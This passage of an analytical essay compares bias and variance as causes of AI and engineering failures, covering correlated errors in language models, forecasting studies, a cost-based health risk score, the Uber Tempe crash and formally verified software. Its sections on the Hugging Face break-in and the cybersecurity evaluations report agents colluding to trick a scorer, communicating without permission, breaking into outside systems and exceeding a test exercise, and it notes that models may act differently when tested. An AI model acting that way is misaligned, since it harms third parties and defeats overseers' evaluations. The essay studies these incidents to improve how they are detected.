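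Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to screen applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If firms ranked people independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that difference is legitimate, since some applicants were better suited to the job, but an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to be judged differently by another firm than if the firms' errors were independent.

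### A vote on Colombian law

A test with newer models shows both the limits and the value of voting. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. They set the models to choose their most probable words, so the results reflect differences between models rather than variation between reruns. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

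A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. Using the best model is better if it is already known, but identifying it requires questions with known answers. Without such questions, a vote is safer than picking a model at random.

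Manrique and colleagues note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group had knowledge that no vote could recover. The figure is not evidence of that knowledge, because 15 independent random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer 98.7% of the time.

All the models got the same five questions wrong, in some cases because of the exam itself. One question relied on a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. Only the other two clearly point to a weakness in the models, which tended to choose a specific, plausible option when the right answer was "both" or "none".

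*Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) found a shared error unrelated to answer options. It compared 16 models' ratings of primary-school mathematics lessons with trained observers' ratings and with how much the teachers' pupils went on to learn. The models agreed with each other more than with the observers, and their ratings were often negatively related to learning. Combining the models made this worse. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, so changing either would have fixed little. The comparison with the observers is not entirely fair, because they watched the lessons on video while the models had only transcripts, and measures of a teacher's effect on learning are noisy. Neither problem explains why the models agreed so closely with each other.

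### How many opinions ten copies are worth

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, convert correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models the average correlation was 0.40, so ten different models are equivalent to about 2.2. Adding forecasters cannot raise the equivalent number of independent forecasters above 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.5 for copies of one model and 2.5 for different models. In a simulated betting market, ten copies of one model were right 68% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70% of the time.

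Part of the correlation comes from preference training, in which developers tune a model towards answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, this step raised the correlation between runs from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. If the runs are otherwise independent, the formula for rare failures gives variance shares of about 36% before the step and 20% after it. The mistakes that remained after training were more consistent across runs.

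On TruthfulQA, bias outweighed variance even before preference training. This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' finding that the variance share rises with length, because the questions were short and had two possible answers. TruthfulQA also focuses on popular misconceptions, which models are particularly likely to repeat. Begin and colleagues used only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so the exact correlations may not apply to the largest current systems.

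### Correlated forecasts and leaked answers

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation between different models for real-world events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some added noise.

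The events were in the past, so the models could have learned some outcomes from their training text. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and almost certain. With those questions removed, the correlation was 0.78. This check misses questions where only one or two of the models had learned the outcome, so it only reduces the problem.

The way Spiro calculates the errors is a bigger problem. Each error is the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Since the same outcome is subtracted from every model's forecast, the errors move together even if the forecasts do not. Take two machines that pick probabilities at random between 0 and 1, for events that happen half the time. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is

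(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

The machines' errors are almost as strongly correlated as those of the three language models, even though the machines share no information or misconceptions. A correlation of 0.77 on this measure therefore does not show that language models share many forecasting errors, although they may well do so.

### What "bias" means in two studies of forecasts

Two other studies from 2026 split the errors of language-model forecasts into components, and their results appear to disagree. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the BIN model, which divides forecasting error into bias, missing information and noise. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, to forecast news events, and rewarded each copy with a different one of five scoring rules. Under all five, a forecaster does best on average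 by stating its true belief, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize different mistakes. For example, Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to mistakes at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to mistakes near 50%.

They tested each copy on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question. The table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

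| Scoring rule used as reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

For four of the five rules, most of the improvement came from reducing bias, but in the human forecasting tournament, a short course in probability worked mainly by reducing noise. The models' bias was probably a tendency to overestimate how likely events were, since only 28.5% of the events happened and the trained copies gave low probabilities more often than the original.

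These numbers measure changes in error, so they do not show what share of the original error was bias or noise. The differences between rules are also uncertain, because the main comparison used only one trained copy per rule. When Turtel and colleagues trained three copies each with the logarithmic and Brier rules, the overall scores of copies trained with the same rule differed by more than the two rules' average scores did. The contrast in the table between less noise and more information persisted.

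Turtel and colleagues also scored the median of the five forecasts, which allows a rough estimate of rerun variance. Using the median lowered the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179. Averaging five forecasts would remove four-fifths of the rerun variance, so if a median works about as well as an average here, that variance was about 0.009, or 5% of the score. The other 95% came from unpredictable events, missing information and mistakes the model would make again.

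Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly opposite split in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, with squared bias making up 2 to 9% of the error and variance 91 to 98%. They asked four models to predict prices in betting markets about the war in Ukraine, such as whether Russia would capture a certain town by a certain date. They averaged over markets and dates, not over repeated answers to one question. Errors that a model would repeat if asked about the same town again, but that cancel out across towns, therefore count as variance, just as they would count as noise in BIN. Unpredictable price movements also count as variance.

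| Study | What the average covers | What counts as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated answers to one question, with the results then added up over questions | A mistake the model repeats on that question |
| Turtel and colleagues | 965 questions with five forecasts each, pooled | Probabilities that are too high or too low overall |
| Khandoga and colleagues | Different betting markets and dates | Predictions that are too high or too low overall, compared with later market prices |

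The 5% figure for rerun variance does not conflict with the 91 to 98% figure for variance, because most of the variance in the higher figure could consist of errors that each model would repeat on the same question.

The small overall bias that Khandoga and colleagues found also matters more than its share suggests. With only basic market information, three of the models overestimated Russian advances by an average of 2.0 percentage points compared with later prices. Adding news and other sources in English raised this to 3.4 points. When the added material moved a prediction towards capture, the move was wrong 64 to 72% of the time. Such moves were wrong about as often for the fourth model, whose training data included the period in question. Adding Ukrainian military sources lowered the average bias only slightly, to 3.2 points.

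Someone interested in a single town would hardly notice a bias of that size among the other errors, but it matters more to an analyst who averages the predictions for 65 towns to judge the course of the war. If bias accounts for 5% of the squared error for one town and the remaining errors are independent, averaging divides their contribution to the squared error by 65 and leaves the bias unchanged. Bias then makes up 77% of the squared error in the analyst's overall estimate.

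## Which errors lie behind safety failures

Researchers could measure bias and variance in language models because they asked many questions and could compare the answers with the truth. Someone investigating an accident usually has a single event and a record of what the system did. Three questions help to sort such failures:

1. Does the failure recur when someone runs the same case again?
2. Would more data of the same kind have prevented it?
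3. Would a different assumption or objective have prevented it?

If a failure comes purely from misspecification, the answers are yes, no and yes. Estimation error contributed if more data would have prevented the failure, and rerun variance contributed if the same trained model fails on one run and succeeds on the next.

Reruns can mislead investigators, though. If an agent fails in 1% of its runs, investigators need about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing another failure, so a few reruns without a failure prove little. A failure that recurs in every rerun may still come from estimation error, which investigators can check only by retraining the model.

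A restart can also hide a structural fault. In 1991 an American Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a rounding error that grew while the system ran. Prokop judges in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* that a reboot would have cleared the error. But it would have built up again after every reboot.

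In the second question, "the same kind" means data from the same source, recorded in the same way. If a model fails at night because all its examples come from daytime, it needs different data, and the cause is shift. The third question also has a weakness, because in hindsight people can think of a rule that would have prevented almost any accident. The answer is informative only if the better assumption covers a class of cases, and it is better evidence about the developers if they could have known about that class beforehand.

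### Cost in place of illness

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score on one widely used algorithm. The algorithm predicted health care costs, which the health systems used as a measure of need. But Black patients have less access to care, so their care costs less than that of equally ill White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

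A fixed formula gives the same patient the same score every time, so the failure recurs. More data would not have prevented it, because the algorithm did not lack information about its target, which was cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients.

More data could even make things worse. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one receives $8,000 of care a year and the other $5,000. A model fitted to few patients might miss what separates them, predict $6,500 for both, and rank them equally. With more data, it would learn to predict $8,000 and $5,000, and the second patient would drop down the list.

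Changing the objective does help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats the case as label bias, a systematic difference between the outcome recorded in the data and the one that matters. Health systems can reduce this bias by predicting something closer to illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions. The developers of AEquity, a tool for finding such problems, report that it could identify the least biased of three possible outcomes using data from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

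All three answers therefore point to misspecification, but only because the goal was to find sick people. An insurer who wanted to forecast next year's spending could use the same model without this problem.

### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The table is a shortened version of the log in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

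| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
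| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it failed to detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road. Its design also made no allowance for jaywalking. When it predicted a collision, the car was little more than 20 metres from her, but needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph at its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had also programmed the car to wait a second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on a human operator to step in.

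Uber later reran the crash in simulation, using software that kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing anywhere. The new version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that different assumptions would have prevented the crash, although Uber ran the test itself and had changed several things at once.

It is less clear whether more data would have helped. Uber did not lack examples of jaywalkers, since test operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. But the old software could sometimes predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian. With more training examples of people pushing bicycles at night, it might have recognised her consistently. If so, estimation error also contributed to her death.

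The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The same operator might have looked up on another evening, so this part of the failure would not recur every time.

But Uber had made such a lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video of them at work. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber's safety plan assumed that operators would stay alert, although the company already had evidence that some did not.

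### Three cars in one closure

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. The department's spokesperson described what the cars did but gave no technical cause.

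The failure recurs, and the number of cars that entered a single closure suggests that they made a shared error. Suppose ten cars reach each closure and each has a 1% chance of driving in. Three or more would enter the same closure about once in every 9,000 closures if their errors were independent, but once in every 100 if all ten always responded alike.

A shared error need not come from a wrong assumption, though. If the cars run the same software, they will also share any mistake caused by having too few closures in the training data. The recurrence after May doesn't show which kind of error was responsible either. Waymo may have corrected an assumption that wasn't the cause, or it may have found the right problem but trained on too few examples of it. Without a technical account of the cause, nobody outside the company can answer the second and third questions.

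### The July break-in by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the results of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. About 1,200 agents helped one another to cheat on the tasks, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

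The 700 agents that did the same thing do not count as 700 independent reruns, because they were in contact with each other and hundreds joined within hours of one agent's discovery. Incidents at other times and places are better evidence that the failure recurs. OpenAI has said that its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents broke out of restricted environments to cheat, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

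More training on the same tasks with the same scoring would probably not have helped, because it would have kept rewarding whatever raised the score. An objective that reliably gave no credit for cheating might have helped. The score was therefore a misspecified proxy for solving the tasks honestly. This is an inference, since METR and Redwood looked at what the agents did and the reasons they gave, not at how training had produced the behaviour.

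A factual mistake also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to cheat, but many wrongly believed the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. Correcting that belief might have removed their main reason for the attack, but it would not have stopped them from cheating.

### Decisions that change with retraining

To find errors caused by noise, researchers usually have to train a model more than once. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, did this with COMPAS, a data set that researchers often use to predict whether offenders will reoffend. They trained 101 models of the same type on different resamples of the data. For each person in a separate test set, they then measured self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree. If a share p of the models predicts that someone will reoffend, this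 is approximately

self-consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

It equals 1 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. For about half the people it was below 0.7, meaning at least 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which resample the model was trained on.

A trained model gives the same person the same answer every time, but a retrained one may give the opposite answer. An official who reran the original model to check a disputed prediction would therefore miss this failure.

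Cooper and colleagues propose combining the models and declining to answer when self-consistency is too low. They tested a threshold of 0.75, which requires about 85% of the models to agree. On an older data set for predicting people's incomes, single models were wrong 17% of the time. The combined model was wrong in 8% of the cases it answered. The error rate would have been close to 40% in the cases it declined.

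More data should make the models agree more, and Cooper and colleagues note that most data sets in this field have fewer than 25,000 examples. But on a data set of 244,107 New York mortgage records, the method still declined to make a prediction in many cases. More data may also bring agreement without much accuracy. If someone has a 52% chance of reoffending, a model with unlimited data will always predict that they will, and it will be wrong 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For people like this, estimation error makes the decision arbitrary, but nearly all of the error rate comes from irreducible noise.

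The answer to the third question is also partly yes here. The models had to give everyone a yes or a no, and letting them abstain removes the most arbitrary decisions. Someone then has to decide those cases another way, and human judgments can be noisy too.

Cooper and colleagues found that individual models had very different error rates for particular groups, and that most of the disparities disappeared when they combined models. A racial or other disparity measured in one model may therefore be due to chance in training. Combining models would not have helped in the health care case, because each retrained version would still predict cost. Measuring self-consistency would not have revealed that problem either, because the measure does not use the true outcomes.

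### Specification errors in older systems

Individual cases cannot show how common each cause is. Safety engineers have counted the causes of failures in conventional control systems and software, where the nearest equivalent of misspecification is a faulty specification, the description of what the system should do. One count comes from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the incident analysis from its 1995 edition. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents:

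| Primary cause | Share of incidents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 44% is imprecise because it comes from only 34 incidents. Even if these were a random sample of all such failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. They were probably not a random sample, because HSE published the booklet to show that obvious defects could have been prevented.

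*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a blog post, summarises a 1993 study by Lutz, who classified 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo. About half (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo) were functions that the programmers had included but that behaved wrongly. These faults, along with omitted operations and wrong limits, arose mainly because developers had misunderstood or overlooked a requirement. In nearly half the errors of this kind, a requirement was missing.

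Engineers found all these errors during testing, so they are near misses rather than accidents. Lutz also found that errors unrelated to safety more often came from the later design stage. This may explain why a NASA presentation (2016) seems to conflict with these findings. It reports that coding, interface and integration faults were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common, but it counts all software problems, including those that do not affect safety.

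Prokop's count, the most recent, covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, mostly in aerospace. In 85% of them, the software produced a wrong output instead of stopping. Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented 40% of the incidents. That code was usually missing because nobody had anticipated the situation. Ordinary programming mistakes accounted for only 16%.

Prokop acknowledges that the 40% figure relies on hindsight. When F-22 fighters first deployed overseas in 2007, their software failed as they crossed the international date line. An extra line in the requirements would have prevented this, but Prokop doubts that requirements are ever detailed enough to cover such cases and suggests that a realistic test might have found the problem.

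A more basic limit of all these counts as evidence about AI is that programmers wrote the software by hand instead of fitting it to data, so statistical estimation error hardly arises. The counts compare mistakes about what a system should do with mistakes in building and running it. They suggest that faulty specifications cause a large share of safety problems, but they can't show how that share compares with the share caused by limited data or unlucky training runs.

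No comparable count seems to exist for AI incidents. METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, but a list of incidents does not show how often each cause occurs. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. To sort the incidents by type of error, investigators would also need to rerun each case many times and, where possible, retrain the model.

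### Does noise go unrecorded?

Investigations may overstate how often failures have structural causes, because random errors leave little evidence. Investigators can point to a requirement missing from a document, or show that Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. But if a model rejects someone because of an unlucky resample of its training data, the model is working as designed and nothing looks unusual. Cooper and colleagues found arbitrary predictions for nearly a quarter of the people in one test set, and an investigation of any one of those predictions would probably have missed the cause.

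This could greatly distort the counts. Suppose investigators are four times as likely to find the cause of a failure when a specification is at fault as when something else is. If 44% of the explained failures come from faulty specifications, then about 16% of all failures do. Nobody knows the real ratio, so we can't conclude from the counts or the well-known cases that most failures are structural.

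One reply is that structural errors deserve more attention even if they are less common, because they do not average out across copies. Suppose three computers vote on each decision, and each computer has a one in a thousand chance of error. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a million decisions. If the errors all come from software the computers share, the majority is wrong once in a thousand. Prokop warns that a single software error can affect every redundant computer at once.

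Writing separate programs does not fully solve the problem. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant and co-authors in which programs written from the same specification failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Since 40% of the incidents in the aerospace count involved missing code, Prokop recommends that backup systems start from different requirements as well.

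The reply is strongest where safety depends on backups or averaging. Without either, a shared error causes no more failures on average than independent errors with the same failure rate, though the failures occur in the same places. A shared error can also be easier to fix, because one correction repairs every copy.

An error that begins as noise can also be repeated everywhere a model is used, because a developer usually trains the model once and copies it to every car, clinic or court. For example, 50 of 101 possible models might predict that a defendant will not reoffend, but if every court uses the same one of the other 51, every court will get the opposite prediction.

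## Which checks catch which errors

A court that reruns its model on a disputed case gets the same prediction every time, even if a retrained model would give the opposite one. Checking a model means changing one thing, such as the run, the data or the conditions, and comparing the answers, so an error that stays the same under that change goes unnoticed.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
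|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same case | Rerun variance, including failures that happen only sometimes | Whether a repeated answer is wrong |
| Refitting with more data | Estimation error, if the test error falls | Approximation error, faults in how people collected the data, a wrong target |
| Held-out test from the same source | Total error under familiar conditions | The cause of the error, the effects of shift, a wrong scoring rule |
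| Voting among copies of one model | Cases on which the copies disagree | Mistakes that most copies make |
| Asking different models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that the models share |
| Tests under changed conditions | Reliance on patterns that hold only in the training conditions | Changes that nobody thought to test |
| Comparing data simulated from the model with real data | Wrong assumptions about the shape or scatter of the data | People or cases missing from the real data |
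| Independent review of the objective | A proxy that differs from what people want | Random errors, and assumptions that reviewers and developers share |
| Monitoring in use | Failures under real conditions, including unforeseen ones | Failures that leave no record or that nobody recognises |

### Reruns and extra data

Reruns are most useful when a failure is serious but intermittent. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of the model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. If every run had the same chance of this, a single run would have missed the problem 79% of the time, and ten runs would have missed it about 10% of the time.

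Comparing the 43 runs with each other would not have revealed everything that contributed, because the model had internet access in all of them. AISI had given it that access deliberately, as was its standard practice then, and has since stopped doing so.

Voting and measures such as semantic entropy have the same limit as rerunning. Using different models helps somewhat more, but by the estimates in an earlier section, ten of them are equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

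Comparing test errors after fitting a model on half the data and then on all of it can show how much estimation error remains. If estimation error is proportional to 1/n, doubling the data halves it, so the remaining estimation error equals the drop in test error. For the straight line through the parabola, going from 50 to 100 observations lowers the expected error by 0.0018, leaving the same amount of estimation error. In many large models, error falls more slowly. If estimation error is inversely proportional to the cube root of n, the amount remaining is nearly four times the drop, and a modeller who assumed 1/n would stop collecting data too early.

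### What a test covers

A held-out test measures how often a model fails, provided that the test cases resemble the cases in use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without an intervention, and for 95% confidence the bound has to rise to about three failures per million miles. The test no longer supports even that bound if other drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them.

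For language models, the resemblance between the test and ordinary use can fail in a worse way, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Training can also make a test less informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. If it has, a high score would be weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, however many questions the benchmark contained.

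Changing the conditions can expose a wrong assumption even when nobody knows the right answer. The engineer who ignored friction would get different efficiencies from gentle and strenuous effort. A correct model would give the same figure for both, so the difference is a sign of a wrong assumption, even to someone who doesn't know about friction.

A modeller can also find wrong assumptions by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing it with the real data. Suppose that where a lane splits, half of all drivers steer 10 degrees left and half steer 10 degrees right. A single bell curve fitted to these angles has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. In data simulated from that curve, about 38% of drivers steer within 5 degrees of straight ahead, where no real driver goes. The average and spread match the real data because the curve was fitted to them, so the modeller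 has to compare something else, such as the share of drivers who steer nearly straight. This check would not have caught the error in the vaccine surveys, because the simulated answers would have been compared with real answers from the wrong people.

### Objectives and records

None of these tests checks whether the target is the right one. Someone reviewing an objective has to ask what could score well and still be bad, as when researchers asked whether patients with equal predicted costs were equally ill. They needed a measure of illness other than cost to answer that, because the algorithm's accuracy at predicting cost could not show how ill patients were. Reviewers who share the developers' view of what counts as success may never look for such a measure.

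Monitoring relies less on foresight, but someone still has to decide which records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have had internet access, and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had left out. Staff came across those transcripts while assembling material to share with METR.

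Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have found the fourth incident, because the mistake was in choosing which transcripts to read. Anthropic then searched about 481 million. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This search had much better coverage, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

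### Dividing a budget

Nobody can afford every check, so developers have to choose. Suppose a system's answers have a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16 across independent reruns. Leaving out irreducible noise, the expected squared error of the average of k runs is

error = 0.04 + 0.16/k

Halving the bias would cut the squared bias to 0.01.

| Runs averaged | Error with the original bias | Error with half the bias |
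|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A developer with a single run per answer should start by adding runs, since a second run reduces the error by 0.08. With four runs, halving the bias reduces the error as much as adding twelve more runs. Adding runs without reducing the bias can't bring the error below 0.04.

It makes sense to spend each dollar where it removes the most expected harm. At one cent per run, twelve extra runs on each of 10,000 decisions cost $1,200, so halving the bias is better if it costs less than that. The developer pays for the correction once but pays for reruns at every decision, so the case for correcting the bias gets stronger as the number of decisions grows.

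A review may fail to find the bias, which is a reason to spend on reruns instead. If a review has a one in five chance of halving the bias, it reduces squared error by 0.006 on average, less than the 0.008 from adding a fifth run. When reruns are cheap and nobody knows where the bias is, reducing noise can be the better use of money even though bias is harder to remove. The rule refers to harm because squared error is only a proxy for it, and a rare but disastrous error can deserve more of the budget than a frequent but trivial one.

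### Where to take measurements

Bias matters far more in one particular decision, which is where to collect data. In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) consider an experimenter who wants a good straight-line approximation between −1 and 1, when the true curve is a quadratic. The experimenter may also take measurements outside that range. Let s be the spread of the measurement points (their root-mean-square distance from the centre) and a the curvature relative to the noise. For points placed symmetrically, the average squared error is proportional to

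[1 + 1/(3s²)] + a²[s⁴ − 2s²/3 + 1/5]

The first bracket comes from variance and the rest from bias. Widely spaced points pin down the line's slope, so an experimenter who ignored bias would spread them as far as possible. The best spread is very different once bias counts at all:

| Balance of the two errors | Best spread |
|---|---|
| Variance only | As wide as possible |
| Variance four times as large as bias | 0.72 |
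| Variance and bias equal | 0.62 |
| Bias only | 0.58 |

Widening the spread from 0.58 to 1 reduces the variance term by a third but makes the bias term six times as large. Even an infinite spread would only halve the variance term, because spreading the points out doesn't improve the estimate of the line's height.

Box and Draper conclude that if experimenters must simplify, they might do better to ignore sampling variation than to ignore bias. This applies to where measurements are placed, not to how many are taken. When bias and variance contribute equally to the total error, more measurements would still reduce the half that comes from variance. They also admit that their idea of a typical case, in which the two contributions are about equal, is imprecise.

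Box and Draper add that an experiment should be able to reveal that the line is wrong. If the experimenter takes half the measurements at −1 and half at 1, a straight line passes exactly through both averages, so the data can't show the curvature. A few measurements in the middle would show it, and the designs Box and Draper favour include these centre points.

Lahlou and colleagues suggest using their error-predicting model to choose where a system collects data next, because a system that collects data where models disagree will miss regions where all the models make the same mistake.

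### Proofs and their assumptions

Tests examine a sample of cases. Software engineers use formal verification to try to cover all of them. They write a precise specification of what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. The result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of test cases, but it holds only if the proof's assumptions are true.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three formally verified programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. The search took more than eight months. None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to coordinate.

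| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |

Verdi's developers, for instance, assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request. When only part of it arrived, the server crashed. Chapar's server was written for a reliable network, so a message that arrived twice could overwrite newer data with old. The proofs were valid, but they assumed a more reliable network than the real one, so these bugs are examples of misspecification without any estimation error.

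The specifications were harder to judge. IronFleet contained code to discard duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about the omission and did not consider discarding duplicates part of the guarantee. Many users of such a library would have expected it to be included, so even experts can interpret the same guarantee differently.

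The proofs were still useful. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs in the records of mature unverified systems, but none in these three research prototypes. They also built a toolkit that tests the boundary between proved and unproved code. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, though that rate may overstate how well it would detect new ones, because they designed it after finding these.

To test a specification, they break the program on purpose and see whether verification fails. If the broken program still passes, the specification has probably left something out. The same technique would suit AI objectives. For example, the developer of a reward model could give it answers known to be bad and look for high scores.

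More recent evidence concerns a weaker use of formal methods. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, has written about bugs in programs that implement Raft, the protocol Verdi uses. Raft has a formal specification, but these programs had no proof that their code follows it. Antithesis argues that such code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, whether the programmers are people or language models. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also says that programming without the specification would have produced far more bugs, which fits the earlier study.

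### The case for proving AI systems safe

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to offer guarantees of this kind. They propose using a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

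Their main argument is that finding no failures in a test is weak evidence when the stakes are high. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory.

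An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is actually safe over n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

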